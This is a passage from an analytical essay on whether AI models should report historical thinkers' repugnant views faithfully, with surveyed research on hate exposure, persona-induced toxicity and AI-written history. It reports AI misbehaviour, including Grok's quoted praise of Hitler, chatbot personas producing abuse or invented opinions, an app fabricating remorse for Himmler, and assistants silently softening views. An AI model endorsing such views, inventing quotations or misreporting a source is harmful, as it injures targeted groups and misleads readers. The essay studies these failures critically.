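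Outside researchers could run a small version of this test on open models, since developers sometimes publish versions from intermediate stages of training, as Tülu 2's did. They would need the companies' help to test leading commercial assistants. Some companies already train helpful-only versions for their own safety testing, so the main extra expense would be paying scholars to read the answers.

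## What harm can come from stating the views faithfully?

If training penalises offensive text, an assistant may become less likely to report Aristotle's views accurately. A developer may accept this loss of accuracy if accurate reports cause harm. Such reports could hurt members of the groups under attack, persuade readers, or supply text that someone passes on without attribution. Children use assistants, and some adults ask about historical thinkers as a pretext for obtaining offensive text. Most research on these harms concerns raw hate speech or chatbots speaking in the first person, so it is more directly relevant to impersonation than to attributed reports.

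### Injury to the people under attack

A black student who asks about Kant may read an accurate statement that he ranked black people, and therefore her, near the bottom of humanity. In *Call me by my name*, Bianchi (2024) argues that people who use slurs to demean others help to shape harmful identities for their targets, themselves and bystanders. Her argument is about speakers who mean the insult. Philosophers disagree about how much of the insult remains when someone only reports it, and *Words in Motion* (2021) addresses the related question of who is then responsible for the derogatory content.

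Experiments suggest that attributing a slur to someone else removes part of the offence. *How bad is it to report a slur?* (Cepollaro, Sulpizio and Bianchi, 2019) found that people judged a slur less offensive in an indirect report than in a direct assertion, though still offensive. *Slurs in quarantine* (Cepollaro, Sulpizio and colleagues, 2024) compared Italian slurs and ordinary insults in direct assertions, full quotations, partial quotations and indirect reports. Every kind of report reduced the offence without removing it. Indirect reports were more offensive than full quotations for slurs, but not for insults. The paper suggests that speakers use quotation marks to distance themselves from the word.

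An assistant can state Kant's ranking or Aristotle's doctrine without a slur. If a thinker's exact word matters, these results favour quoting it over using it in a paraphrase. But the experiments measured how offensive people found short sentences, so they don't show how a reader feels about a calm summary of a philosopher who thought her inferior.

Research on distress has a similar gap. Madriaza, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media*, reviewed 55 studies published between 1996 and 2021. Exposure to hate raised depressive symptoms by about 1.1 standard deviations, a very large effect, but that estimate combines only two experimental results. In surveys, exposure was associated with slightly lower life satisfaction. Participants had encountered the hate online, in traditional media or in political propaganda, not in a teacher's account of somebody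 else's bigotry.

The best reply to the injury argument is that the student asked. Someone who asks what Kant thought about race has chosen to read the answer, unlike someone who comes across abuse in a news feed. The answer may still hurt, and someone who asks for a general introduction to Kant may not expect his views on race. Injury is therefore a reason to take care over wording and over when to raise the subject. The injury argument is stronger against impersonation, where the character may insult the reader directly.

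### Persuasion and borrowed authority

A repugnant view may gain prestige from Aristotle's name and more from an assistant's confident prose. A reader might also remember the argument and forget whose it was.

Madriaza and colleagues found some evidence that exposure to hate makes attitudes towards the targeted groups more negative. Across eight experimental results, the effect was 0.41 standard deviations. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the average exposed person was more negative than about 66 per cent of unexposed people, compared with 50 per cent if exposure had no effect. The margin of error is wide, from almost no effect to about 80 per cent. Exposure did not increase support for hate content or political violence.

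One proposed mechanism is desensitisation. In *Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization*, Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski (2018) argue from two national surveys and an experiment with 76 people that repeated exposure to hate speech dulls people's reaction to it and so increases prejudice. But The Journalist's Resource reports that in one analysis of the surveys, frequent exposure was associated with less prejudice after the researchers accounted for desensitisation, a result they could not explain.

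The material in such experiments differs from an attributed report. Participants in the brain-imaging study *Exposure to hate speech deteriorates neurocognitive mechanisms* read imitation forum comments, including one that urged Europe to defend itself against "the hordes". The writer of such a comment invites readers to share his contempt, whereas an answer about Aristotle explains what Aristotle believed and why.

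Participants in *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation* (Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues, 2025) came closer to reading as a student does, because they acted as judges. In the study, 2,622 people in Germany and the United States each rated eight invented social media posts and said what should happen to the senders. Those asked about their own attitudes after this task were about 8 percentage points less likely to agree that people should be free to voice deeply offensive opinions than those asked before it. In Germany, they were also about 5 points less likely to support an anti-Muslim statement.

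Reading hateful posts critically therefore did not make these participants more hateful, at least in the short run. It did dull their reactions, since they rated later posts as less hateful than the first one. The effects were small. The posts were also crude assertions, whereas Aristotle offers an argument, which might persuade a reader who would dismiss an insult. No experiment seems to have given people an attributed account of a historical thinker's bigotry and measured their attitudes afterwards.

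Reporting a view faithfully offers some protection, because a full report includes the thinker's reasons, which the reader can then reject. The assistant can also add a criticism as a caveat. That is harder when the assistant impersonates the thinker, because a character who stays in role will defend the claim against the reader's objections, leaving only the reader to argue the other side.

### New abuse in a historical voice

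Some people who ask for a dead bigot's opinions want new abuse of a living group. The best-known evidence on what chatbots produce in character is *Toxicity in CHATGPT* (Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues, 2023), which tested the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT in March 2023. The study used 90 personas: 69 real people, including 15 dictators, 12 common names, and 9 generic characters such as "a good person" and "a bad person". In each role, the model made statements about countries, religions, races, professions and other subjects, and completed sentences taken from the web, producing more than 500,000 outputs in total.

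They scored the text with Perspective, an automated service that rates from 0 to 1 how rude or disrespectful a comment is. Unless noted, their figures for statements come from requests for something negative. They also measured how often the model complied when asked for toxic text.

| Persona | Toxicity score | Complied with requests for toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 13% |
| Businesspeople | 0.15 | 52% |
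| Politicians in democracies | 0.18 | 59% |
| Sportspeople | 0.24 | 55% |
| Journalists | 0.29 | 70% |
| Dictators | 0.40 | 86% |
| "A bad person" | 0.62 | 96% |

These scores overstate the typical answer, because the researchers sampled five answers for each pairing of persona and subject and kept the most toxic. Even so, the personas clearly made the model more likely to produce abuse. Even when the researchers asked only for "something" about a subject, with no negative word, more than 8 per cent of the answers scored above 0.5.

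The study did not measure fidelity. Perspective scores rudeness, so it could give a harmless joke containing an insult a higher score than a courteous defence of slavery. Many of the opinions were also invented. The simulated Muhammad Ali mocked members of one profession for scrolling through Instagram, and the simulated Steve Jobs called the European Union "a bureaucratic nightmare". Personas scored as more toxic when another OpenAI model judged the person bad (a correlation of 0.7), which suggests that the model was partly imitating reputations. Deshpande and colleagues warn that such output may defame the people imitated.

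Later models vary widely in how much a persona raises their toxicity. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method for four Chinese models and collected more than 1.4 million texts. It divided each model's toxicity with a persona by its toxicity without one. The persona "a nasty person" raised DeepSeek-V3's toxicity more than tenfold in some conditions. For Tencent's Hunyuan, the ratio for strongly negative characters mostly stayed between 1 and 1.3, but Hunyuan also refused most often. One character raised the toxicity of Baidu's Ernie more than fortyfold, largely because its starting score was close to zero. The ratio doesn't show how toxic the output became, since a rise from 0.01 to 0.40 and one from 0.02 to 0.80 are both fortyfold.

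Those ratios come from generic characters rather than historical people. In another test, *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gave GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3 eight invented toxic personas and a standard questionnaire about moral values. In character, all three models gave care and fairness low weight. So safety training did not stop these models from adopting ugly values in a role, though questionnaire answers are much milder than a page of abuse.

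Nobody in these experiments asked what a thinker had written, so the experiments show a danger in impersonation, particularly when the model extrapolates the thinker's views to living groups. An attributed report gives a user with bad intentions only what the thinker already said. If the user then asks for the thinker's opinion of people the thinker never discussed, the assistant can say that no such opinion exists.

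### Grok and Hitler

In July 2025 Grok, the assistant that xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler in posts under its own name. When a user asked which twentieth-century figure would best "deal with this problem", meaning Jewish people, Grok answered, "Adolf Hitler, no question." NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) links the posts to a new instruction in Grok's system prompt not to "shy away from" politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated.

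When another user asked why, Grok replied that Hitler would round people up, strip them of their rights and eliminate them in camps, and added, "Effective because it's total" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). xAI removed the new instruction that Tuesday and deleted many of the posts. Elon Musk, who owns the company, said that Grok had been too eager to please its users.

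Hitler's regime stripped Jews of their rights and murdered them in camps, and any honest account of it includes those facts. Grok's reply was praise because it recommended these acts in its own voice, when a user asked who should act against Jews now. An assistant could report the same crimes without endorsing them by writing, "Hitler held that Jews were a mortal threat to Germany, and his regime murdered about six million of them." The episode is a strong argument against letting an assistant endorse such views, but not against letting it report them.

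It also counts against the hope that an assistant with fewer restraints will be more truthful about the past. Two months earlier, Grok had said it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jewish deaths, a statement Czopek classes as Holocaust denial.

### Excerpts without their frame

Anyone can share a screenshot of a simulated Hitler without the notice that he is simulated. *AI and the Holocaust* (Makhortykh, 2024), a report for UNESCO and the World Jewish Congress, describes faked videos in which Hitler or a celebrity reads from *Mein Kampf*, with few clues that they are fake. In one case, someone used a voice-cloning tool to make the actor Emma Watson appear to read the book. The videos spread from the forum 4chan to other sites. Makhortykh adds that people who know such fakes exist may start to doubt genuine recordings.

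The words in those videos had been in print since the 1920s, and only the imitated voice was new. A text chatbot that speaks as Hitler imitates less of him, but it still produces first-person lines that can pass for quotations. Someone can strip the attribution from a report on Aristotle, but that leaves only a summary of a passage they could have copied from any translation.

This reply is weaker for obscure material. An assistant that turns a rambling, forgotten pamphlet into a clear modern argument for the same conclusions makes the propaganda more usable, even if the first line names the pamphleteer. The assistant can reduce this risk by attributing the claims throughout its answer ("he claimed", "he offered no evidence") and by preserving the original's weaknesses, which accuracy requires anyway.

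### Young users and the practice of teachers

Popular Science's *‘Historical’ AI chatbots aren’t just inaccurate—they are dangerous* reports that the Historical Figures app, which included a simulated Hitler, was advertised as suitable for anyone over 9. A child is less likely than an adult to recognize a simulated Nazi's lies. Ekaterina Babintseva, a historian of technology at Purdue University, told the magazine that ChatGPT also obscures where its knowledge comes from, so students don't learn how historians build an account from evidence.

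Guidance for teachers who present such material to the young distinguishes studying a perpetrator's words from acting out the events. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Guidelines for Teaching About the Holocaust* call simulations "pedagogically unsound" even when a teacher prepares carefully. Students often forget the purpose of the lesson and may leave believing they know what it was like to suffer or to take part. The museum recommends primary sources and survivor testimony instead. It notes that most of the documents come from the perpetrators, and it wants students to ask who created a source, for whom and why.

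Echoes & Reflections' *Why Simulation Activities Should Not Be Used* (2023) describes lessons in which selected students wore a yellow star for a day and could not use some of the school's bathrooms. The organisers meant to build empathy, but many such lessons ended in distress and complaints. The Anti-Defamation League, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, says in its own *Why Simulation Activities Should Not Be Used* that these exercises can lead students to defend oppressors or identify with them. It too recommends primary sources. Makhortykh quotes a similar warning from the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance that some young people may "become excited by the power and even the 'glamour' of the Nazis".

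These warnings are about students who play a part, whereas a student questioning a chatbot is only its audience. Makhortykh addresses that case. In the Historical Figures app, a simulated Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, claimed to have tried to prevent violence against Jews. Makhortykh objects that the claim is false and that such impersonations normalise antisemitic and violent ideologies. An accurate simulation would still face the second objection, because it would make the case for Goebbels's hatred. An attributed report avoids both problems, since it can state both what Goebbels claimed and that he was lying.

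Makhortykh does not reject all conversational technology. He describes Dimensions in Testimony, a project in which students ask questions of a recorded Holocaust survivor and software selects a reply from the survivor's filmed answers. The software can pick an unsuitable answer but cannot invent one. An assistant that answered questions about a thinker by selecting passages from his books would have the same advantage, if it chose representative ones.

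#### Speaking for slaveholders in person

Some educators do use the first person. In 1994 Colonial Williamsburg, a Virginia museum where costumed staff portray eighteenth-century people, re-enacted a slave auction in which black employees played the people for sale. Civil rights groups objected in advance, and one official who came to protest said after watching that he had changed his mind. The performers could respond to their audience in person, and costumed interpreters can also step out of character when a visitor needs a direct answer.

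College students take on harder roles in Reacting to the Past, a set of classroom games that began at Barnard College in the 1990s. One game is set in 1845, when Frederick Douglass published the story of his life in slavery, and some students have to argue for slavery. They prepare from period texts, their classmates argue for abolition, and the instructor discusses the game with the class afterward. The ADL's worry about defending oppressors still applies, and an instructor has to consider how difficult either role could be for a black student. But the class hears the proslavery case together with the answers to it.

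A person alone with a chatbot that defends slavery hears no opponents and has no discussion afterwards, unless the developer builds them in. These practices therefore support supervised impersonation for particular lessons, but give little support to an app that offers impersonation to anyone at any time.

### An adult with a question about a text

Suppose an adult reading the *Politics* asks an assistant what Aristotle thought of slavery. She already has the book, so a faithful answer gives her no new material for propaganda, and she asked what he thought, so the assistant has no reason to compose new abuse. The answer could still hurt her, because attributing the view to Aristotle reduces the offence without removing it. She may also find his argument persuasive. Those risks justify careful wording and perhaps a sentence on where the argument fails, but not softening his view, which would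 leave her with a false belief about the text she is reading.

More of the case against impersonation holds up, even for adults. An assistant playing a historical thinker can insult the reader, defend the thinker's claims against her, and invent quotable lines. She didn't ask for any of this, and the assistant can answer her fully in the third person.

An assistant usually cannot confirm that its user is an adult. Even if the user is a minor, the assistant should report the author's beliefs accurately, though the user's age affects how much graphic detail to include and how much context to add. The museum and the ADL recommend primary sources for school students, and many of those sources record what perpetrators believed.

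## What is lost when the views are softened?

An assistant that softens a thinker's views may spare some readers an insult and leave propagandists with less to copy, but the loss falls mostly on people who asked because they wanted to learn.

### A false belief about the record

A student who reads that Aristotle reluctantly accepted slavery now believes something untrue about the *Politics*. If she then reads the book, she may look for the source of his reluctance and take his report of the critics in chapter 3 as a hint of his own doubts.

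Such errors may also stay in readers' memories. In *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested what people remembered after reading about the Seattle General Strike of 1919. In the first experiment, 193 people read either a ChatGPT summary or a blog post by experts. In the second, about 1,900 people read ChatGPT summaries or Wikipedia articles about the strike and a student protest movement. Both times, readers of the AI summaries answered more factual questions correctly, even when the summary had a political slant. In the first experiment, the researchers told ChatGPT to cover the test questions and answers, which may have helped its readers. The summaries were accurate, but readers who cannot tell that a claim has been softened have no obvious reason to forget it sooner than an accurate one.

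### Remorse that nobody showed

The apology that the Historical Figures app invented for Himmler is a moral error as well as a factual one. People tend to judge a wrongdoer less harshly if he repents, so the false apology gives Himmler credit he did not earn and wrongs the people he had killed.

Softening the views also misrepresents how the crimes came about. A reader who believes that Himmler's actions went further than he intended will look for an accident or a loss of control, and miss that an organiser of mass murder could be proud of it and believe he was doing right. Similarly, if she believes that slaveholders were all secretly uneasy, abolition will seem inevitable, and she will struggle to see why abolitionists had to argue so hard.

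### Frederick Douglass and the claim he answered

In July 1854 Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, gave an address at Western Reserve College in Ohio. Early in the printed version, *The Claims of the Negro Ethnologically Considered*, he quotes a long defence of slavery from the *Richmond Examiner*, a Virginia newspaper. The *Examiner* dismisses as irrelevant any argument about how comfortably enslaved people live. It concedes that if black people have the same right to liberty as white people, then holding them as slaves is "the greatest wrong and robbery". It then denies that they have this right, claiming that they are not men.

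Because of this concession, Douglass needs only to show that black people are human to condemn slavery on the newspaper's own terms. He says he could answer with ridicule, denunciation or argument, and hardly knows which he will use. He objects that proslavery writers compare uneducated black people with exceptional men such as the senators Henry Clay and Daniel Webster, a standard very few people of any race could meet. He points to black people's speech, reason, hopes and ability to learn. He then borrows another author's definition, that human beings resist their circumstances as well as adapt to them, and describes a black man who yokes oxen and would rather bridge a river than swim it.

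Suppose an assistant has told a student only that Southern newspapers defended slavery as an economic necessity. She won't understand why Douglass mentions the oxen and the bridge. He will seem to her to be proving something nobody had denied, and she may decide the speech is padded or naive. She also can't appreciate how effective his reply is, because she doesn't know what the *Examiner* had conceded.

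Douglass next turns to common ancestry. Josiah Nott, George Gliddon, Louis Agassiz and Samuel Morton had argued that the races had separate origins, so showing that someone was human no longer settled whether he shared ancestors with everyone else. Douglass admits that neither side can prove its case without the Bible, and he proposes to weigh the evidence. The website Theories of Race describes him as a relentless close reader of these writers. Douglass says that the question underlies the whole dispute over slavery. Nott had made the same connection in 1850 in *An Essay on the Natural History of Mankind*, which he delivered to the Southern Rights Association and which, according to its title page, views the subject "in connection with" slavery. If an assistant presents Nott as an early anthropologist with some outdated ideas, Douglass appears to be needlessly disputing science.

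Douglass chose to repeat the *Examiner*'s claim even though it denied his own humanity. According to an editor's note to a later edition, his address drew such wide public interest that it was also published as a pamphlet, which circulated in the North, the West and Europe to counter proslavery science.

### A system with a part missing

Softening can also hide what a repugnant view contributes to the rest of a philosophy. Aristotle opens the *Politics* by rejecting the idea that a statesman and a slave master do the same job on different scales. He later explains that a master rules people who are slaves by nature, while a statesman rules people who are free and equal. Natural slavery therefore helps him define political rule. He also holds that citizens need leisure to develop virtue and take part in politics, and that in the best city slaves would ideally farm the land. A student who has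 never heard of natural slavery may conclude that Aristotle offered this life to everyone, and she won't know whose labor was meant to support it.

Philosophers can argue about how much of Aristotle's thought depends on his doctrine of natural slavery, and much of his ethics may not. But a student has to know that he held the doctrine before she can consider whether to set it aside.

An account of Kant's ethics that omits his ranking of races gives the reader no reason to ask whether his principles covered everyone, a question on which Mills and Kleingeld disagree.

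Softening can also remove associations from the language of a whole period. Grigorian and Yaghoobian give the example of a Victorian research model that cannot associate "progress" with "dominion". A general assistant should be able to tell a student that many Victorians made this association, though it doesn't need to share it.

### Why silent softening is worse than refusal

If the assistant refuses, the student knows she still has no answer, whereas a softened answer makes her think she has one. She may repeat it in an essay, where her readers won't know that it came from an assistant. Refusals are also easier for the developer to fix, because users complain about them and testers can count them without knowing any philosophy, while a tester has to know the *Politics* to recognize a softened answer.

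Silent softening also makes accurate answers less useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student asks about 100 thinkers, of whom 50 held mild views and 50 held repugnant ones. The assistant reports all the mild views correctly but turns 15 of the repugnant views into mild ones. Of the 65 mild accounts she reads, only 50, or 77 per cent, are true. If the assistant had refused in those 15 cases, every mild account would have been true. This is unfair to people such as Georg Forster, because a reader cannot tell his real protest against the cruelty of slavery from an invented one.

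If the student later opens the *Politics* and discovers the change, she has reason to doubt the assistant's other answers, including the correct ones. For example, when it tells her that Aristotle's argument never mentions skin colour, she may suspect that it is softening his views again. Propagandists can exploit that suspicion by claiming to tell people what chatbots hide. How much trust readers lose in practice is unknown.

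Refusal has drawbacks too. "Aristotle accepted slavery" is incomplete but true, and a student learns more from it than from a refusal, especially if she has no other source. A refusal may also make the view seem too powerful to examine. The assistant can reduce these drawbacks by saying what it is leaving out and naming the book where the view appears.

### How hearing the past changes people's view of it

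Many people believe that their society used to be more moral. The psychologists Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert call this the illusion of moral decline, because in surveys repeated over many years, people have rated their contemporaries' morality about the same each time. Softened accounts of historical figures could strengthen the illusion. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) tested whether talking to a model trained only on old texts would weaken the illusion.

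Researchers recruited 240 English-speaking adults in the United States and Britain and randomly assigned 121 of them to talkie, a model whose training text stops at 1930, and 119 to GPT-5.5, a modern OpenAI model. The participants rated the morality of people today and in the past, learned which kind of model they had, and asked it a few questions. They then tried to predict its moral judgements, chatted with it again, and repeated the ratings.

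The prediction task used unfinished sentences such as "Striking or spanking a child who misbehaves is". Participants guessed whether the model would call the act good, bad or neither, and what reason it would give. Talkie completed this one with "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse". It called marriage between people of different races "unsuccessful", on the ground that racial differences are hostile to harmony. Each participant had a practice sentence and four others, drawn at random from a set of 12 that also covered contraception, the death penalty and paid work by married women, and could try each one up to three times. Another language model scored every guess from 0 to 5, giving 5 for the right side with much the same reason, 3 for the right side with a different reason, and 1 for the opposite side.

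For the main measure, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much people value being kind, honest, nice and good today, and how much people valued these things about 100 years ago. The researchers subtracted the rating for the past from the rating for today, so a negative score means the participant saw a decline.

| | Talked to talkie | Talked to GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score before | −0.80 | −0.61 |
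| Average score after | 0.07 | −0.54 |
| Change (from unrounded scores) | 0.87 | 0.08 |
| Rating of people 100 years ago | fell from 5.49 to 4.66 | fell from 5.54 to 5.39 |
| Share who said people value morality less today | fell from 61.2% to 40.5% | fell from 53.8% to 50.4% |

Perceived decline shrank by 0.79 points more in the talkie group (95 per cent confidence interval 0.44 to 1.15). The two groups' average changes differed by a little over half a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.56). Ratings of people today hardly moved, so nearly all of the change came from a lower opinion of the past. A second measure, of how well people lived up to their values, showed a similar but smaller difference, with a change of 0.82 in the talkie group and 0.21 in the other group.

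Compared with the GPT-5.5 group, participants who talked to talkie reported that the conversation had changed their picture of past and present more. One wrote, "The world isn't great today but it has drastically improved." The talkie group was not significantly more likely to say that the conversation had made them reconsider their own values. This is mildly reassuring if the worry is that period opinions will win readers over, although the researchers did not measure prejudice towards the groups that talkie disparaged.

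#### What the experiment leaves open

The experiment supports the case against softening only indirectly, because it compared a voice from the past with GPT-5.5 giving its own present-day judgements. To test softening, the researchers would need a third group who talked to a model playing a tolerant, regretful person from 1930. That group might finish with a rosier view of the past than it started with, but nobody has tested this.

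Participants also used talkie through a moderated interface, so they may not have seen everything it would have produced. The models differed in size, style and ability as well as in date. The talkie group knew they were talking to a historical model, and this alone could have prompted them to think again about the past. Yakura and colleagues suggest using talkie's web-trained twin as a closer comparison. They measured the effect only minutes after the conversation, and it may not last.

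In 94 of 300 trial answers, GPT-5.5 commented on the question instead of taking a side, so the researchers had to restrict it to a positive or negative verdict before using it in the prediction task. This suggests that people who use the model normally would get fewer clear moral judgements from it than the participants did.

The choice of questions matters too. All 12 concerned contested subjects, and the two models took opposite sides on 10 of them. The talkie group therefore saw many of the points on which past and present differ most before rating how much people of the past valued kindness and honesty in general. Their average score ended close to zero, roughly where the survey evidence would put it, but different questions might have lowered it less or more, and a lower opinion of the past is not always more accurate.

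### Knowing about past racism and seeing it today

Softened history might also affect how people judge the present. Nelson, Adams and Salter (2013), in *The Marley Hypothesis*, proposed that white Americans perceive less racism today than black Americans do partly because they know less about past racism.

Researchers asked 199 white students and 74 black students to judge whether statements about past racism were true or false. Some statements described documented incidents, and others were plausible inventions, included to check whether students simply believed every story of racism. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Claims of “Post-Racial” Society and Other Denials of Racism May Reflect Ignorance*, the black students accepted more of the true statements but no more of the false ones. They also perceived more racism in the present, and the gap in knowledge statistically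 explained part of that difference. But the white students came from a Midwestern university and the black students from two historically black universities, so differences between the institutions could have contributed to the results.

Later studies had conflicting results. Strickhouser and colleagues (2018), in *Ignorance of History and Perceptions of Racism*, ran two replications in a different region and found no significant gap in knowledge between black and white participants, so such a gap could not explain their different perceptions. Bonam, Nair Das and colleagues (2019), in *Ignoring History, Denying Racism*, found the gap among black and white students at one racially diverse university.

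Political differences between the samples may explain some of the conflict. Ethan Zell, who worked on the failed replications, told PsyPost that white participants in more conservative samples might know less about historical racism (*Ignorance of history may partly explain why Republicans perceive less racism*). He and his colleagues tested this by giving 463 white adults a 16-statement quiz. *Ignorance of History and Political Differences in Perception of Racism* (2022) reports that white Republicans knew less than white Democrats and perceived less racism, and that the gap in knowledge partly explained the difference in how the two groups judged individual incidents.

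These quiz results are correlations. People who already see racism around them may read more about its history, which would produce the same pattern. Experiments that teach the history are better evidence of cause, but their results are also mixed. Bonam and colleagues taught some participants about racism in the history of US housing policy, and they acknowledged more systemic racism than a control group did. Rojas Melo Silva, Salter and Bonam (2025), in *Perceptions of racism in voter suppression*, gave a similar lesson about voting policy to some of their 243 participants. The lesson was most effective among people for whom racial identity mattered little. It reduced the racism perceived by white participants who identified strongly with their race.

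The studies also tested knowledge of events and policies, and a student might know exactly what Kant wrote about race and know nothing about American housing. The studies give some support to the idea that sanitised history makes present injustice harder to recognise, but accurate history will not persuade every reader. The case for telling a student what Kant wrote doesn't depend on whether it changes her politics.

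### How AI-written history shifts opinion

An answer can influence its reader even when every fact in it is correct. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read about the Seattle strike and the 1968 student protests that led to the founding of ethnic studies departments. Each participant read either Wikipedia's summaries or GPT-4o's, which were written with its default framing, a liberal framing, or a conservative framing. Participants then gave their views on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored these views from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

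| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 |

The differences are small but statistically significant. The default result matters most here because nobody had told GPT-4o to persuade anyone. But the default summaries had no significant effect on liberal, moderate or conservative readers when the researchers looked at each group separately. Karell says in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* that the modest effects could build up if someone often uses chatbots to look up facts.

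If a difference in emphasis can shift opinions, misstating what a thinker believed could plausibly shift them too, but the study doesn't show in which direction. A gentler account of Jefferson might make one reader more relaxed about racism and another more confident that the American founders believed in equality for all. The study covered only two events and one older model, and its questions to readers were about politics rather than the past. It also shows that factual accuracy doesn't make an answer neutral, so an assistant that states a repugnant view faithfully can still influence readers through what it emphasises.

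### Can a milder answer still be faithful?

One defence of restraint is that an assistant can often state a view accurately without using offensive language. "The *Richmond Examiner* held that black people were not human and so had no right to liberty" contains no slur, and it gives a student what she needs to understand Douglass. But milder wording can weaken a view if the harshness was part of it. "Luther called for firm action against the rebels" avoids his comparison with killing a mad dog, but it also hides his call to kill them.

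Many readers don't need the full text. The teaching organisation Learning for Justice offers a classroom version of Douglass's address that leaves out his opening remarks and starts with the *Examiner*'s claim. A child can learn that Aristotle thought some people were born to be slaves, and that he was wrong, without studying every step of his argument. Someone who asks about his biology may not need to hear about slavery at all. None of these omissions misleads the reader about the views of Aristotle or the *Examiner*.

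A harsher answer isn't always more accurate, even from a model trained on period texts. Yakura and colleagues compared talkie's positions with the oldest available results for the eight questions they had adapted from Gallup polls, and talkie agreed with the majority on five. Opinion may have changed before the polls, which date from 1936 or later, but the comparison doesn't establish that talkie represents what most people thought in 1930. Because old texts represent their period unevenly, Yakura and colleagues describe such a model as an extension of the surviving written record, not a sample of the population.

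*Do LLMs Rewrite History?* acknowledges that historians' consensus can shift as new evidence or interpretations appear, so an account that seems softened today may later prove correct. If a scholar found a letter in which Kant withdrew his ranking of the races, the milder account of his final view would become the accurate one, but a rater's discomfort with the 1788 essay is not evidence of what Kant believed.

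## May an assistant say that the thinker would have changed his mind?

An assistant can report a thinker's view correctly and then undermine the report by adding that he would have changed his mind. "Aristotle defended slavery, but he would surely reject it today" describes the *Politics* accurately, yet it makes his defence sound like a slip he would have corrected given more time. The claim about what he would think today is an extrapolation that may be true, but the assistant has to know whether it is answering a question about what Aristotle believed or what he would believe now, and what would count as evidence.

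### Three different questions

Aristotle's texts are evidence of what he held, but saying what he would think if someone brought him to the present means predicting one man's behaviour, which depends on how long he stays and whom he meets. He might be appalled by us after a week, but after ten years among people who despise slaveholders he might agree with them, out of conviction or to keep his friends. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a paper on what goal to give an extremely powerful AI, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. He expects that even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage and might wonder whether ending slavery had been a good idea if it led there.

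What Aristotle would endorse after ideal reflection is a question about his reasons. To answer it, we remove the mistakes from his beliefs and values and work out what the rest supports. The answer can differ from a prediction of what the living Aristotle would say, because he might be too proud to back down even if his own premises, once corrected, gave slavery no support.

### Theories of ideal reflection

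Philosophers developed theories of ideal reflection because people often want things by mistake. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In a sense, Fred wants box B, since he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

Peter Railton built an account of a person's good on this idea. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, quotes Railton's definition, on which a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he were "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" and made no errors in reasoning. The informed self advises the actual one. Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), gives a similar account of reasons for action, on which people have reason to do what their fully rational selves would want them to do. He expects fully rational people to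 agree with one another.

John Rawls described a method called reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. He later distinguished a narrow version, which removes inconsistencies among the person's existing beliefs, from a wide one, in which the person also weighs rival moral theories.

Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, is that the AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to their own ideals and had developed further together. He also classifies extrapolations by distance, which is useful for dead thinkers too. An extrapolation is short-distance if the person would readily agree once someone explained it, medium-distance if he would first need long education and argument, and long-distance if he would find it incomprehensible. Yudkowsky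 thinks a helpful friend should attempt only short-distance extrapolations. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should accept his answer.

Aristotle had heard critics call slavery contrary to nature, and he still disagreed. He had not heard every argument, but the claim that he would reject slavery assumes at least a moderate departure from his actual views.

None of these theories was designed for reporting a dead man's opinions. Railton's account concerns what is good for a person, and being served by slaves may well have been good for Aristotle. Yudkowsky imagines a machine that might have a complete readout of someone's brain, whereas an assistant has some of Aristotle's books. An assistant extends these theories if it uses them to say what Aristotle would have thought just.

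### Is the corrected thinker still the same thinker?

Connie Rosati and David Sobel raised the best-known objections to idealised advisers. Rosati's first is that the actual person may not care what the adviser wants. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, gives the example of someone who lacks empathy and freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser must have empathy to understand how the friends feel, but she may be no more moved by the adviser's wishes than a chocolate-hater would be by those of an imaginary chocolate-lover. In a similar case from Shemmer, an uneducated labourer's informed self has learned mathematics and longs to tackle a difficult problem, which has little to do with a good life for the labourer.

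Both critics also doubt that a fully informed adviser is possible. To be fully informed about slavery, Aristotle would have to know what it is like to be a slave, and also what it is like to be a master who has never imagined a slave's life. As Shemmer summarises the objection, taking up one of these points of view excludes the other. *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of Sobel's argument on the forum LessWrong, describes two ways round the problem. The adviser could live the lives one after another, but earlier lives would then affect how he experienced later ones. Or he could forget each life before starting the next, but then his separate verdicts might conflict, with no obvious way to combine them. Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), concluded that the approach was unworkable.

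These objections are strongest against accounts that require *full* information. Norlin notes that Rosati might accept an account based only on what a person would want if she knew everything she could know. The LessWrong outline makes the related point that an adviser who may sometimes err doesn't need to know everything. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati differently, by counting a person's ideals among her motivations, so that the adviser can appeal to the kind of person she hopes to become.

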